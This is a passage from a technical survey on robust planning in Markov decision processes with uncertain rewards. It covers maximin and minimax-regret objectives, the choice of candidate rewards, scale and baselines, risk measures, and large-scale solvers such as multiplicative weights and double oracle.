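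With that exclusion, the maximin policies had better worst-case returns than the earlier method, Occupancy-Regularized Policy Optimization, which penalises $\sqrt{\chi^2}$ without subtracting $c^2$. The tests covered traffic control, pandemic policy, glucose monitoring, a tomato-watering gridworld and language-model training. The maximin policies were trained on the quantity used to score them, so some advantage was to be expected. Training the earlier method's classifier for longer improved that method's worst-case returns and reduced its visits to unfamiliar pairs, so some of the gap came from poor estimates of the ratio.

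Liu and colleagues give a variant for rewards that are non-negative combinations of known features, but one step is questionable. To get a closed formula for the worst weights, they transform the features so that the average product of any two different features is zero, and then require the new weights to be non-negative. Non-negative weights on the transformed features can correspond to negative weights on the original ones, so the computed worst case may belong to a reward function outside the intended set. In a listed MDP, the planner can instead keep the original features, replace the fixed variance with an upper limit, and dualise the resulting convex set. The worst case over this larger set may be lower than over the intended set, but it is still a valid guarantee.

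## Choosing the candidate rewards, their scale and the baseline

A solver will return a maximin policy for any set of rewards, including a badly chosen one. The planner has to decide which reward functions to include, what units and zero point each should have, and whether to judge policies by their returns or by how those returns compare with a baseline policy's. In the two-state example, each of these decisions can change the maximin policy.

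### Where candidates come from

The candidates can come from a team that disagrees about a task, or from one designer who has written several reward functions and cannot choose between them. In *Simplifying Reward Design through Divide-and-Conquer* (2018), the designer writes a separate reward function for each environment instead of one for all of them. The method treats these as independent evidence about a single true reward function and combines them into a posterior distribution over possible reward functions. It then plans with the posterior mean, which ignores the remaining uncertainty. A maximin planner could instead use reward functions sampled from the posterior as its candidates.

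Hadfield-Menell, Milli and colleagues (2017), in *Inverse Reward Design*, derive a posterior from a single reward function. They treat the one that the designer wrote, the proxy, as evidence about what the designer wants in the environment the designer had in mind. Rewards are weighted sums of features, with weights $w$. The model assumes that a designer is more likely to write a proxy if optimising it in that training environment does well under the true weights. By Bayes' rule,

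$$P(w \mid \text{proxy}) \propto \frac{\exp(\beta\, w\cdot\tilde\phi)}{Z(w)}\,P(w),$$

where $\tilde\phi$ is the vector of expected feature totals that an agent collects in the training environment when it optimises the proxy, $P(w)$ is the prior, and $\beta$ measures how good a designer the model assumes. The term $Z(w)$ adds up the same exponential over all the proxies the designer could have written, so weights under which every behaviour scores well gain no advantage.

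In the main example, the designer of a robot thought only of dirt, grass and a target. The training map contains no lava, so the weight on lava has no effect on behaviour there, and the proxy reward gives no information about it. On a map with 5% lava, the robot then plans for the worst case over a sample of weight vectors and enters the lava less often than a robot that treats the proxy as the true reward. The advantage remains when the robot has only raw observations and no lava feature, but the task is much harder for every method when the proxy relies on a terrain classifier.

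A finite sample of reward functions can miss the worst case. Suppose two unfamiliar terrains are each harmful in 10% of samples, independently. Among 50 samples, there is a 99.5% chance that at least one makes a given terrain harmful, but only about a 40% chance that at least one makes both harmful. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues found that taking the minimum separately at each time step avoided lava much more reliably than taking it over whole trajectories, and they suspect that missed worst cases explain the difference. But the stepwise minimum also lets the adversary switch candidates during the run, which makes every policy in the two-state example worthless. Drawing more samples is a less drastic remedy, though the worst-case value keeps falling as rarer reward functions turn up.

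Demonstrations are another source. Kim, Deshmukh and colleagues (2026), in *Inverse Reinforcement Learning without an Optimal Demonstrator*, consider several imperfect demonstrators. The planner declares a limit $\epsilon_j$ on how far demonstrator $j$ falls short of the best possible return, and keeps every reward function that respects all the limits. If $x_j$ is the demonstrator's occupancy measure, these are the reward functions $r$ for which some $v$ satisfies

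$$\sum_s p_0(s)v(s) - \sum_{s,a} r(s,a)x_j(s,a) \le \epsilon_j, \qquad v(s) \ge r(s,a) + \gamma\sum_{s'}P(s' \mid s,a)v(s')$$

for every demonstrator, state and action. As in the dual program, $\sum p_0(s)v(s)$ is an upper bound on the best return under $r$. All the constraints are linear in $r$ and $v$ together, so when the transitions are listed, the planner can use the merged program for polyhedral sets and doesn't need the oracle that Huang and colleagues use.

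Each new demonstrator can only shrink the set of candidate rewards. If the declared limit on its shortfall is too strict, the true reward function is removed and the maximin guarantee no longer holds. When the true shortfalls are unknown, Kim and colleagues suggest starting with loose limits and tightening them gradually.

In a gridworld test, each demonstrator knew the correct use of only one of 20 portals. The researchers picked one reward function from the set and measured how far the return of the truly optimal policy fell below the best possible return under that function. The average shortfall was 0.389 with one demonstrator and 0.043 with 20. With a standard method that fits a reward function to the pooled demonstrations, the shortfall fell only from 0.564 to 0.550. This suggests that combining demonstrations from people with limited knowledge can narrow down the reward function considerably.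 But the experiment tested a single selected reward function, not a maximin policy over the set.

### Sets that make the guarantee empty

No policy can guarantee a return above zero if the set contains the reward function that is zero everywhere. The same is true if the set contains both $r$ and $-r$, because a policy's returns under the two differ only in sign, so the lower one is at most zero. This limit also applies to the set that Huang and colleagues use.

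Adding the zero function to $r_1$ and $r_2$ in the two-state example makes every policy a maximin policy, since all returns are non-negative. The choice then depends entirely on how the planner breaks ties. Adding $-r_1$ and $-r_2$ instead is worse. If the agent also has an idle action $d$ that stays in $s_0$ and gives zero reward under every candidate, the maximin value is 0 and only the policy that idles forever attains it.

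The usual remedy is to normalise. For instance, when the signs of the features are known, one can require the feature weights to be non-negative and add up to 1. Kim and colleagues apply the same rule to the rewards themselves, which must be non-negative and add up to 1 over all state-action pairs. This excludes the zero function and prevents the set from containing both $r$ and $-r$.

No demonstration can rule out a constant reward function, which gives the same reward everywhere, because every policy is optimal under it. Kim and colleagues recognise that such functions cannot be used to distinguish good behaviour from bad. Including one in the candidate set also caps the worst-case return that a maximin planner can guarantee.

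For instance, suppose a demonstrator in the two-state example always takes $b$ and is exactly optimal. Count $s_1$ as having one action, and let $\rho$ be the reward for action $a$. The other two rewards then add up to $1-\rho$. "Always $b$" earns $1-\rho$ and "always $a$" earns $2\rho$, so the demonstration implies $\rho \le 1/3$. The constant function has $\rho = 1/3$ and gives every policy a return of 2/3. Both the demonstrator's policy and the policy of taking $a$ half the time guarantee 2/3.

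Knowing how much better one policy is than another can break this tie. If the planner knows that "always $b$" beats "always $a$" by at least 0.4, then $\rho$ is at most 0.2, and "always $b$" becomes the only maximin policy, with a guarantee of 0.8. Kim and colleagues allow such constraints when this information is available. They also select a single reward function by maximising the gap between the demonstrators' average return and that of a poor baseline policy. This excludes constant functions as long as some function in the set gives a positive gap.

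### Scale and offset

Normalising the set as a whole does not make its members comparable. In the two-state example, with $x = x(s_0,a)$ as before, the returns are $V_1 = x$ and $V_2 = 3 - 1.5x$. If the planner multiplies $r_2$ by 10, the second return becomes $30 - 15x$. The returns are then equal at $x = 1.875$, and the probability of taking $a$ rises from 0.75 to about 0.97. High returns under $r_2$ are now easy to get, so the maximin policy is directed almost entirely at $r_1$.

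If the planner instead adds 1 to $r_2$ at every step, the second return becomes $5 - 1.5x$. This return never falls below 2, which is the most the agent can earn under $r_1$, so "always $a$" is optimal. Neither change affects which policies are best under $r_2$ alone, so checking each reward function separately cannot reveal the problem.

Potential-based shaping can introduce an offset by accident. Designers use this technique to make learning faster without changing the best policy. They choose a number $\Phi(s)$ for each state and add $\gamma\Phi(s') - \Phi(s)$ to the reward for moving from $s$ to $s'$. Over a run, the discounted additions cancel in pairs:

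$$\sum_{t=0}^{\infty}\gamma^t\big[\gamma\Phi(s_{t+1}) - \Phi(s_t)\big] = -\Phi(s_0).$$

The return of every policy therefore changes by the same amount, $-\sum_s p_0(s)\Phi(s)$. If the designer shapes only $r_2$, with $\Phi(s_0) = -2$ and $\Phi(s_1) = 0$, the new reward function gives 1 for $a$, 2 for $b$ and 3 for each step in $s_1$. Its return is again $5 - 1.5x$, so the maximin policy becomes "always $a$". Shaping is safe if the average of $\Phi$ over the starting distribution is zero, or if the designer uses the same $\Phi$ for every candidate.

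Sometimes the candidates share a natural unit, such as money or hours of delay. Otherwise the planner can choose two reference outcomes, such as shutting down at once and completing the task perfectly, and give them returns of 0 and 1 under every candidate. This fixes the scale and the offset, but it assumes that each outcome is equally good or bad whichever candidate is right. It's worth solving the program at several scales to see how much the policy depends on this assumption. In the two-state example, halving $r_2$ lowers the probability of $a$ to 0.60, and doubling it raises the probability to 0.86.

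When the candidate rewards are different people's utilities, choosing their scale is the problem economists call interpersonal comparison. A person's choices between gambles determine a utility function only up to a positive factor and an added constant, so they cannot show whether one person's gain is larger than another's. A weighted average of utilities requires comparable units, and maximin also requires comparable zero points because it depends on who is worst off.

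This gives people a reason to understate how well off they are. If the person behind $r_2$ reports 1 less for every step, the program uses $V_2 = 1 - 1.5x$ and its solution becomes $x = 0.4$. That person's true return rises from 1.2 to 2.4, and the other person's falls from 1.2 to 0.4.

### Gain over a baseline policy

One way to remove offsets is to judge a policy by its gain over a baseline policy $\pi_0$. Syed and Schapire use the expert as the baseline and solve

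$$\max_\pi \min_k\ \big[V_k(\pi) - V_k(\pi_0)\big].$$

An offset, including one from shaping, appears in both terms and cancels. The planner can always choose $\pi_0$ itself, so the chosen policy is at least as good as the baseline under every candidate. Maximising the lowest return doesn't ensure this. For example, if the agent currently always takes $b$, switching to the maximin policy lowers its return under $r_2$ from 3 to 1.2.

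The gain the planner can guarantee depends on the baseline. In the two-state example without the idle action, every policy is Pareto optimal, so any change makes the agent worse off under one of the candidates. The best guaranteed gain is therefore zero, and the program returns the baseline. The guaranteed gain can be positive when the baseline is wasteful. For example, if $\pi_0$ idles half the time and otherwise takes $a$, its returns are $(1, 0)$. The gains over this baseline are $x - 1$ and $3 - 1.5x$, and the smaller of the two is largest at $x = 1.6$, where both are 0.6.

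Syed and Schapire tested this in a driving simulator with an expert who deliberately drove slowly and badly, with 2.23 collisions and 8 departures from the road per second. Their policy drove at medium speed without collisions or departures, whereas an earlier algorithm that matches the expert's feature totals reproduced all the bad driving. The maximin policy computed without an expert also drove at medium speed without collisions or departures. The baseline mattered more with a fast expert who had 1.1 collisions per second. The learned policy matched the expert's speed and still had 0.5 collisions per second, because driving slower than the expert would have counted as a loss under the speed reward.

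These improvements rely on knowing which features are good. If the planner adds the negative of every feature, any gain under a feature is a loss under its negative. The best guaranteed gain is then zero, and the planner can achieve it only by matching the expert's total for every feature. Syed and Schapire therefore recommend adding a feature's negative only when the feature's sign is uncertain.

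Hadfield-Menell and colleagues encountered the offset problem with their sampled weights. Subtracting the features of the second of two actions from both makes the second action score zero under every weight vector. A worst-case planner then takes the second action unless the first is better under every sampled weight vector. The subtraction doesn't affect a planner that maximises the average. They compared three reference points: the initial state, the average features in the training environment, and a quantity that grows with the total reward available under each weight vector. The training features worked best, which they attribute to the similarity between their training and test maps. They expect the right choice to depend on the situation.

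### Minimax regret

Regret compares a policy with the best policy for each candidate. If $V_k^*$ is the highest return available under $r_k$, the regret is $V_k^* - V_k(\pi)$, and minimax regret makes the largest of these as small as possible. For a finite list, the planner solves one ordinary MDP per candidate to find the constants $V_k^*$, then solves

$$\text{minimise}\quad \delta \qquad \text{subject to} \qquad V_k^* - \sum_{s,a}r_k(s,a)\,x(s,a) \le \delta \quad \text{for every } k,$$

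together with the flow constraints and $x \ge 0$. Apart from the constants, this is the maximin program.

In the two-state example, $V_1^* = 2$ and $V_2^* = 3$, so the regrets are $2 - x$ and $1.5x$. Both equal 1.2 at $x = 0.8$, where the returns are $(0.8, 1.8)$. The maximin policy has returns $(1.2, 1.2)$ and regrets $(0.8, 1.8)$. Minimax regret favours $r_2$ because the agent can lose more return under $r_2$ than under $r_1$.

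Offsets don't affect regret, but scale does, and it pushes the policy in the opposite direction from maximin. Multiplying $r_2$ by 10 multiplies the regret under $r_2$ by 10, so the agent concentrates on $r_2$. A person can therefore gain influence over a minimax regret planner by exaggerating what is at stake for them.

Dividing each regret by the difference between the candidate's highest and lowest possible returns removes the dependence on scale as well. In the two-state example the result is $x = 1$, with returns $(1, 1.5)$, halfway between worst and best under both candidates. But a candidate under which all policies are nearly equal then counts as much as one for which the choice matters greatly. The table shows the probability of taking $a$ under each objective, using the half-idle baseline for the gain:

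| Objective | Original $r_2$ | $r_2$ plus 1 per step | $r_2$ times 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Maximin return | 0.75 | 1 | 0.97 |
| Maximin gain over the baseline | 0.89 | 0.89 | 0.98 |
| Minimax regret | 0.57 | 0.57 | 0.12 |
| Minimax regret as a share of the range | 0.67 | 0.67 | 0.67 |

Regret also depends on actions that the agent never takes. Suppose we add an action that keeps the agent in $s_0$ and gives a reward of 2 per step under $r_1$ and −10 under $r_2$. Neither the maximin policy nor the minimax-regret policy uses this action, but it raises $V_1^*$ from 2 to 4. The regrets become $4 - x$ and $1.5x$, and the minimax-regret policy's probability of taking $a$ rises from 0.57 to 0.89, while the maximin policy stays the same.

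All these programs assume that the agent may randomise. Lutz, Vos and colleagues (2026), in *Optimizing Minimax Regret in Uncertain MDPs with Small Sets of Policies*, prove that minimising the largest regret over a finite set of MDPs is NP-hard for deterministic stationary policies. The MDPs in the set may differ in their transitions, but the problem is NP-hard even if only the rewards differ. In the number-splitting MDP of Chatterjee and colleagues, the best return under either reward function is the sum of the numbers. Minimising the larger regret is therefore the same as maximising the smaller return, which is NP-hard for deterministic policies.

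### Regret over a polyhedral set

For a set given by linear inequalities, regret is much harder to compute than the worst-case return, even if the agent may randomise. For a fixed policy, maximin asks the adversary to minimise $r\cdot x$, which is linear in $r$. For regret, the adversary maximises

$$\max_y\, r\cdot y - r\cdot x,$$

where $y$ is the occupancy measure of the best policy for $r$. The first term is the largest of many linear functions of $r$, so it is convex. Minimising a convex function is easy because any local minimum is also global. Maximising one is generally hard, because different corners of the set can each be a local maximum, and the duality step that handled polyhedral sets no longer applies.

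A convex function on a bounded polytope reaches its largest value at a corner. So if the corners are few and known, the planner can list them and use the linear program for finite sets. In particular, the convex hull of $r_1,\dots,r_K$ has the same minimax regret as the list. Listing the corners is impractical when thousands of rewards each have their own interval, because there are too many. Xu and Mannor (2009) prove in *Parametric regret in uncertain Markov decision processes* that finding the minimax regret policy is NP-hard when the rewards are uncertain.

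Regan and Boutilier (2012), in *Regret-based Reward Elicitation for Markov Decision Processes*, solve the minimax regret problem with a cutting-plane method like the one for maximin. Finding the reward function that gives the current policy the most regret now takes a mixed-integer program with one binary variable per state-action pair, which makes the exact method practical only for small MDPs. Letting the binary variables take fractional values is far faster, and the average error in the minimax regret was well under 10% in their tests. However, this relaxation may miss the worst reward function, so the regret it reports is only a lower bound.

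Another approach first finds all the nondominated policies, meaning here those that are optimal for some reward function in the set. Only these can be the best policy $y$ in the formula. For each nondominated policy, a linear program finds the reward function that maximizes the current policy's regret relative to that policy. These linear programs replace the mixed-integer program.

Oh and Kim (2012), in *A Geometric Traversal Algorithm for Reward-Uncertain MDPs*, find these policies by moving through the space of rewards. A policy is optimal for $r$ if no action in any state improves on it. The policy's values are linear in $r$, so these conditions are linear inequalities, and each nondominated policy is optimal on its own polytope of reward functions. The algorithm works as follows:

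1. Pick a reward function, solve the MDP, and write down the inequalities that bound the policy's polytope.
2. For each inequality, use a small linear program to look for a reward function just across that boundary.
3. Solve the MDP for each reward function found. If its policy is new, repeat the process from there.

The running time is linear in the number of nondominated policies, whereas the earlier πWitness algorithm solves linear programs that grow as it finds more policies. Oh and Kim also give an approximate version that crosses the polytopes along random straight lines. They compared it with a version of πWitness that can stop early, on random MDPs with five actions. These are the average times to bring the error in the minimax regret below 5%:

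| States | Dimensions of the reward set | Nondominated policies | Approximate traversal | πWitness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 16 | 2 | 30.5 | 0.3 s | 2.5 s |
| 32 | 3 | 716 | 3.3 s | 108.9 s |
| 64 | 3 | 1,252 | 22.0 s | 356.8 s |
| 64 | 4 | 10,697 | 26.1 s | 243.1 s |

Going from three to four reward dimensions multiplies the number of nondominated policies by more than eight, and there can be as many as $|A|^{|S|}$. The method therefore suits rewards built from a few features rather than from a separate unknown for every state-action pair. Regan and Boutilier report in *Robust Online Optimization of Reward-uncertain MDPs* that the number of nondominated policies is usually large enough to cancel much of the benefit, so they keep only some of these policies and revise the selection as people answer questions about the rewards.

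### Is maximin too cautious?

Critics most often object that maximin makes agents too cautious. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues concede that their robot avoids not only lava but also unfamiliar good things, such as a pot of gold. In *Bayesian Robust Optimization for Imitation Learning*, Brown, Niekum and Petrik (2020) argue that a car should slow down for an unknown object in the road, but a vacuuming robot has little reason to avoid a new floor pattern.

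Some of this caution comes from a poor choice of zero point. Suppose a third candidate in the two-state example gives a reward of −9.95 for taking $a$ and −10 for every other step. Its return is $-20 + 0.05x$, which is very low whatever the agent does. The maximin policy is then "always $a$", because the third return is always the lowest and is highest at $x = 2$. This candidate alone determines the policy, even though the agent's actions barely change its return. It does not affect the minimax regret policy, because regret under it is at most 0.1.

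A candidate that represents a real but improbable danger is harder to handle. Suppose instead that $r_3$ pays −5 for each step in $s_1$, so its return is $-5 + 2.5x$. The planner gives it a probability of 2% and the other two 49% each. Maximin chooses "always $a$", with returns $(2, 0, 0)$, so one improbable candidate has moved the policy from a compromise to one end of the range. Minimax regret helps here too. It chooses $x = 1.25$, with returns of about $(1.25, 1.13, -1.88)$.

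The planner can remove $r_3$ if there is evidence against it, but removing a candidate only because it lowers the guarantee defeats the purpose of the method.

If the planner has probabilities $p_k$ for the candidates, conditional value-at-risk is a less drastic option. At level $\alpha$, it is the average return over the worst $1-\alpha$ of the probability. Brown and colleagues maximise it with a linear program:

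$$\text{maximise}\quad \sigma - \frac{1}{1-\alpha}\sum_k p_k q_k \qquad \text{subject to} \qquad q_k \ge \sigma - V_k, \quad q_k \ge 0,$$

together with the flow constraints. With equal probabilities, this is the average of the $m$ smallest returns when $1-\alpha = m/K$, so the program has the same form as the stages of lexicographic maximin. By duality, it is also a maximin problem in which the adversary cannot put a weight of more than $p_k/(1-\alpha)$ on candidate $k$. At $\alpha = 0$ the adversary has to use the planner's probabilities, and the objective is the ordinary average. As $\alpha$ approaches 1 the limits disappear, and the objective becomes the minimum.

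A percentile objective, also called value-at-risk, maximises the return that the policy reaches with probability at least $\alpha$. It ignores the remaining candidates. Brown and colleagues note that optimising it is NP-hard, because the planner has to choose which candidates to ignore. For a short list, a mixed-integer program with one binary variable per candidate can make this choice. Steimle (2021), in *Decomposition methods for solving Markov decision processes with multiple models*, describes similar programs for MDPs with several possible models, in which binary variables encode the whole policy. Steimle reports that exact solution has so far been limited to small MDPs.

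These objectives give the following results with the dangerous $r_3$:

| Objective | Probability of $a$ | $V_1$ | $V_2$ | $V_3$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average | 0 | 0 | 3 | −5 |
| Average of the worst 50% | 0.75 | 1.2 | 1.2 | −2 |
| Average of the worst 10% | 0.75 | 1.2 | 1.2 | −2 |
| Average of the worst 5% | 1 | 2 | 0 | 0 |
| Return reached with 95% probability | 0.75 | 1.2 | 1.2 | −2 |
| Minimum | 1 | 2 | 0 | 0 |

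The percentile policy would stay the same if $r_3$ gave −5,000 per step instead of −5, which is a serious weakness when the rare candidate describes a catastrophe. With that change, conditional value-at-risk at every level in the table and the plain average would all switch to "always $a$". Limiting the weights therefore doesn't remove the need to get the scale right. It also reintroduces the probabilities that maximin was meant to avoid, and the 2% in this example may be only a guess.

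Brown and colleagues combine the average return with conditional value-at-risk, weighted by a parameter. They can subtract the demonstrator's return from each return, which removes offsets. They report better expected return and robustness than earlier methods that used only the average or only the worst case.

Regan and Boutilier compared maximin with minimax regret in experiments where a simulated user answered questions such as "is this reward at least 5?". After each answer, the program narrowed the interval for one reward and recomputed the policy. On 20 random MDPs with 10 states and 5 actions, the program using minimax regret found a provably optimal policy after fewer than 100 questions on average, or fewer than two for each of the 50 unknown rewards. The minimax regret policies were also much closer to optimal under the true rewards than the maximin policies. In a larger problem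 about allocating computing resources, with 900 state-action pairs, the program asked about 12% of the pairs when using minimax regret and about 68% when using maximin.

The experiments disadvantaged maximin because each reward had its own independent interval, which makes the maximin guarantee especially pessimistic. The regret method's questions covered rewards that mattered either to its own policy or to the adversary's best alternative, while the maximin method's questions covered only rewards that mattered to its own policy. After the first few questions, the regret method even had the higher worst-case return, which Regan and Boutilier attribute to its more informative questions. A planner who prefers the maximin guarantee could therefore choose questions by regret and compute the final policy by maximin.

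## Solving large instances

Standard software can solve the linear programs described so far when the MDP has a few thousand states. For larger MDPs, the computation required depends on the number of states and the number of non-zero entries in the transitions and candidate rewards.

### The size of the program

For a finite list of candidates, the maximin program has $|S||A|+1$ variables and $|S|+K$ main constraints. An agent on a 256 × 256 grid with four actions has 65,536 states and 262,144 occupancy variables. With 64 candidates, the program has 65,600 main constraints, only 64 of which come from the candidates.

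Memory and speed depend more on the number of non-zero coefficients. An action with four possible next states has at most five coefficients in the flow constraints, one for each next state and one for the state where the agent takes it, or about 1.3 million for the whole grid. Each candidate also adds a coefficient for every state-action pair it rewards, so 64 candidates that reward every pair add 16.8 million. If the candidates are combinations of five features, the planner can add one variable for each feature's discounted total. Then only the five equations that define these totals are dense, and the 64 inequalities contain only the totals and $t$.

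Dense transitions are a bigger problem. In the gridworlds of Syed and colleagues, every action has a 30% chance of moving the agent to a random state. If all states are equally likely, writing these jumps out on the largest grid takes 17 billion coefficients. However, the visits always add up to $1/(1-\gamma)$, so the discounted number of random arrivals is the same constant in every state and under every policy. With $Q$ for the probabilities of the ordinary moves, the flow constraint becomes

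$$\sum_a x(s,a) = p_0(s) + \frac{0.3\,\gamma}{(1-\gamma)|S|} + 0.7\,\gamma\sum_{s',a'} Q(s \mid s',a')\,x(s',a'),$$

which is as sparse as the ordinary moves.

Shrinking the problem before solving it also helps. The planner can delete states that the agent cannot reach from any starting state. Horčík and colleagues point out that some candidates are redundant too. In terms of rewards, a candidate is redundant if it is an average of others, or if its reward is at least as high as some other candidate's for every state-action pair.

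### Simplex, interior-point and first-order solvers

The simplex method can restart from an earlier solution, which helps when the planner adds or rescales a candidate reward function and solves again. On large programs, it may take very many steps between corners of the feasible region.

Interior-point methods usually need only a few dozen iterations, but each iteration requires solving a linear system with about $|S|+K$ equations. The solver does this by factorising a matrix, and the factors can have many more non-zero entries than the original. The factors stay fairly sparse on a two-dimensional grid, but they can fill the memory if each state leads to many unrelated states.

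First-order methods avoid factorising anything. The primal-dual hybrid gradient method keeps current guesses for the visits $x$, the state values $v$ and the weights $w$, and improves them in turn. With a step size $\tau$, it updates the visits by

$$x(s,a) \leftarrow \max\Big\{0,\ x(s,a) + \tau\Big[r_w(s,a) + \gamma\sum_{s'}P(s' \mid s,a)\,v(s') - v(s)\Big]\Big\}.$$

Visits to a pair increase if taking that action looks better than $v(s)$. The method then raises $v(s)$ in states where $x$ has more visits than arrivals, and shifts weight towards candidates with low returns. (These two updates use twice the new $x$ minus the old one, which makes the method converge when the steps are small enough.)

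Each iteration takes little more work than two multiplications by the constraint matrix. Graphics processors (GPUs) do these multiplications quickly, and solvers such as Google's PDLP and NVIDIA's cuOpt use refined versions of the method. However, it may need many thousands of iterations, and reaching high accuracy takes a long time. It suits problems with millions of state-action pairs where an error in the third or fourth digit is acceptable.

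Worst-case theory is a poor guide to actual running times. Syed and colleagues quote a bound for typical solvers that grows as the 3.5th power of the program's size, so quadrupling the number of states multiplies the bound by 128. In their experiments, quadrupling the states from a 128 × 128 grid to a 256 × 256 grid multiplied the running time by 7.3.

### Discount factors close to 1

As $\gamma$ approaches 1, small errors in the flow equations matter more. The visits under a fixed policy solve a linear system. Its condition number, which measures how much the system can magnify relative errors, can be as large as $(1+\gamma)/(1-\gamma)$, which is 3 at $\gamma = 0.5$, 199 at 0.99 and 1,999 at 0.999.

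Suppose a solver misses each of the 65,536 flow equations of the large grid by $10^{-6}$. The errors add up to 0.066, which can shift a return by up to 66 when rewards lie between −1 and 1 and $\gamma = 0.999$. That may be tolerable if returns are close to their maximum of 1,000. But if the agent's only reward is 1, earned once on reaching a goal, no return exceeds 1 and the solution may be worthless.

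Normalising $x$ to sum to 1 makes this worse, because it scales the equations down by a factor of $1-\gamma$ without changing the solver's tolerance. At $\gamma = 0.999$, the same tolerance is then a thousand times looser. With any solver, the planner can check whether the accuracy was sufficient by evaluating the recovered policy from scratch.

A high discount factor also slows ordinary MDP solvers. Each sweep of value iteration over the states multiplies the error by $\gamma$, so reducing the error a thousandfold takes 66 sweeps at $\gamma = 0.9$, 688 at 0.99 and 6,905 at 0.999.

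### Multiplicative weights

If the weights on the candidates are fixed, the planner faces an ordinary MDP, and fast methods exist for those. Several algorithms exploit this by solving a sequence of ordinary MDPs, so nobody has to build the full linear program. Syed and Schapire use multiplicative weights. For the plain maximin problem, with no expert and rewards between −1 and 1, their method starts from equal weights and repeats these steps for $T$ rounds:

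1. Find an optimal policy for the mixture reward $\sum_k w_k r_k$.
2. Compute its return $V_k$ under every candidate.
3. Multiply each $w_k$ by $\beta^{(2+(1-\gamma)V_k)/4}$, then rescale the weights so that they add up to 1.

Here $\beta = 1/(1+\sqrt{2\ln K/T})$, which is slightly below 1. The better the policy does under a candidate, the more weight that candidate loses, so the next policy is optimized with more weight on the others. The output is a mixed policy that draws each of the $T$ policies with equal probability. Averaging their occupancy measures converts it into a stationary policy, and this requires storing only a running average.

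With exact planning, the theorem of Syed and Schapire guarantees a worst case within $\epsilon$ of the maximin value after

$$T \ge \frac{81\,\ln K}{2\,(\epsilon(1-\gamma))^2}$$

rounds. The number of candidates enters only through its logarithm. Accuracy is what costs. For $\epsilon$ equal to 1% of the largest possible return, $1/(1-\gamma)$, the bound is 1.7 million rounds with 64 candidates and 3.1 million with 2,304. Halving the error takes four times as many rounds.

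The method works well with approximate planning. If each policy is within $\epsilon_P$ of optimal and each estimated return is within $\epsilon_F$ of its true value, the guarantee falls by $\epsilon_P + 2\epsilon_F$, regardless of the number of rounds.

In the two-state example, dividing the rewards by 3 brings them into the required range. With $T = 1{,}000$, the weights start equal, which makes "always $b$" the best policy, and they change so slowly that the first 89 rounds all produce it. After that, the method settles into a cycle of three rounds of "always $a$" to two of "always $b$", which are the optimal proportions. Because the average includes the early rounds, "always $a$" makes up only 547 of the 1,000 policies averaged. The averaged policy has returns of 1.094 and 1.359 in the original units, so it guarantees 1.094 instead of 1.2.

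Two repairs take little computation and get much closer to the exact answer. The first leaves the first 89 rounds out of the average, which raises the guarantee to 1.199. The second works better: the planner keeps the distinct policies and solves a small linear program for the best probabilities of drawing them. Here there are only two distinct policies, and the program finds the exact answer at once.

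Syed and Schapire remark that if we want a single stationary policy, at least one of those in the mixture must satisfy the guarantee. This holds for each fixed reward function, since some policy in the mixture does at least as well as the average, but which policy does so depends on the true reward function. In the two-state example, both policies have a worst case of 0, so picking either one loses the whole guarantee.

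### Double oracle

Multiplicative weights finds useful policies but combines them crudely, whereas the oracle algorithms of McMahan and colleagues choose the best combination in every round. An oracle is a routine that finds one side's best response to a fixed choice by the other. The planner's oracle is an ordinary MDP solver, and the adversary's oracle finds the candidate reward function that gives a policy its lowest return.

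The double oracle algorithm keeps a short list of policies and a short list of candidates, and repeats these steps:

1. Solve the maximin problem for the two lists. This gives probabilities for the listed policies and weights for the listed candidates.
2. Find the best policy in the whole MDP for the weighted reward. Its return is an upper bound on the maximin value.
3. Find the lowest return of the current mixed policy over all the candidates. This is a lower bound.
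4. Stop if the best bounds so far are close enough. Otherwise, add the new policy and the new candidate to the lists.

The program in step 1 is the earlier program for mixing deterministic policies, restricted to the two lists. It has one variable per listed policy plus $t$, so its size does not depend on the number of states.

Starting from "always $a$" and $r_1$, the algorithm solves the two-state example in three rounds:

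| Round | Listed policies | Listed candidates | Weights on $(r_1, r_2)$ | Best lower bound | Best upper bound |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Always $a$ | $r_1$ | $(1, 0)$ | 0 | 2 |
| 2 | Always $a$ | $r_1, r_2$ | $(0, 1)$ | 0 | 2 |
| 3 | Always $a$, always $b$ | $r_1, r_2$ | $(0.6, 0.4)$ | 1.2 | 1.2 |

In the first round, the adversary's oracle finds that "always $a$" earns nothing under $r_2$. In the second, the planner's oracle returns "always $b$" as the response to $r_2$. No further policies are needed, and the algorithm draws "always $a$" with probability 0.6 and "always $b$" with probability 0.4.

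Adding a policy to the planner's small linear program adds a column, and adding a candidate adds a constraint. Column generation adds only policies and keeps all $K$ candidates in the program from the start. McMahan and colleagues call this version the single oracle algorithm. The cutting-plane method for convex reward sets adds only candidates. Multiplicative weights also generates columns, but it gives them equal probabilities instead of solving for the best probabilities.

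For the adversary, each new policy is a cutting plane that adds one line to an approximation of $L(w)$, the best return under the weights $w$. The algorithm then moves to the lowest point of this approximation. McMahan (2006), in *Robust Planning in Domains with Stochastic Outcomes, Adversaries, and Partial Observability*, identifies the single oracle algorithm as an instance of Benders' decomposition, a 1962 method for splitting large linear programs. The early lines approximate $L$ poorly, so the weights can jump from one extreme to the other, as they do in the table.

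Generating candidates as well saves memory when there are many of them. McMahan and colleagues consider an opponent who places two sensors among 100 possible positions, giving 4,950 candidates. On their finest grid, with 972,704 state-action pairs, storing every candidate would take about 39 gigabytes. Double oracle stores only the candidates it adds to its list. But the list of policies can also become too long. In a poker game where each strategy took about 7 megabytes, McMahan kept 55 strategies per player and merged the least used ones into an average.

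### Timings from 2003 and 2008

Two early comparisons of the direct linear program with methods that solve ordinary MDPs reached opposite conclusions. McMahan and colleagues planned routes for a robot that had to avoid sensors, with 16 directions of movement. These were their times on a 1 GHz Pentium III with 512 megabytes of memory:

| Grid | Sensor placements | Direct program | Double oracle | Rounds |
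|---|---|---|---|---|
| 54 × 45 | 32 | 57 s | 1.9 s | 15 |
| 54 × 45 | 328 | 104 s | 8.4 s | 47 |
| 94 × 79 | 136 | 2,835 s | 10.5 s | 30 |
| 135 × 113 | 92 | 8,713 s | 18.3 s | 30 |
| 269 × 226 | 32 | Not attempted | 41.1 s | 15 |

Double oracle was at least twelve times faster in every comparison. The largest speedups overstate its advantage because the solver, CPLEX 7.1, ran short of memory on the bigger grids. The oracle times also exclude the overhead of calling CPLEX from Java.

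Syed and colleagues compared the direct program with three versions of multiplicative weights, which differ in how they solve each ordinary MDP:

| Grid | Candidates | Direct program | Policy iteration | Value iteration | Linear programming in each round |
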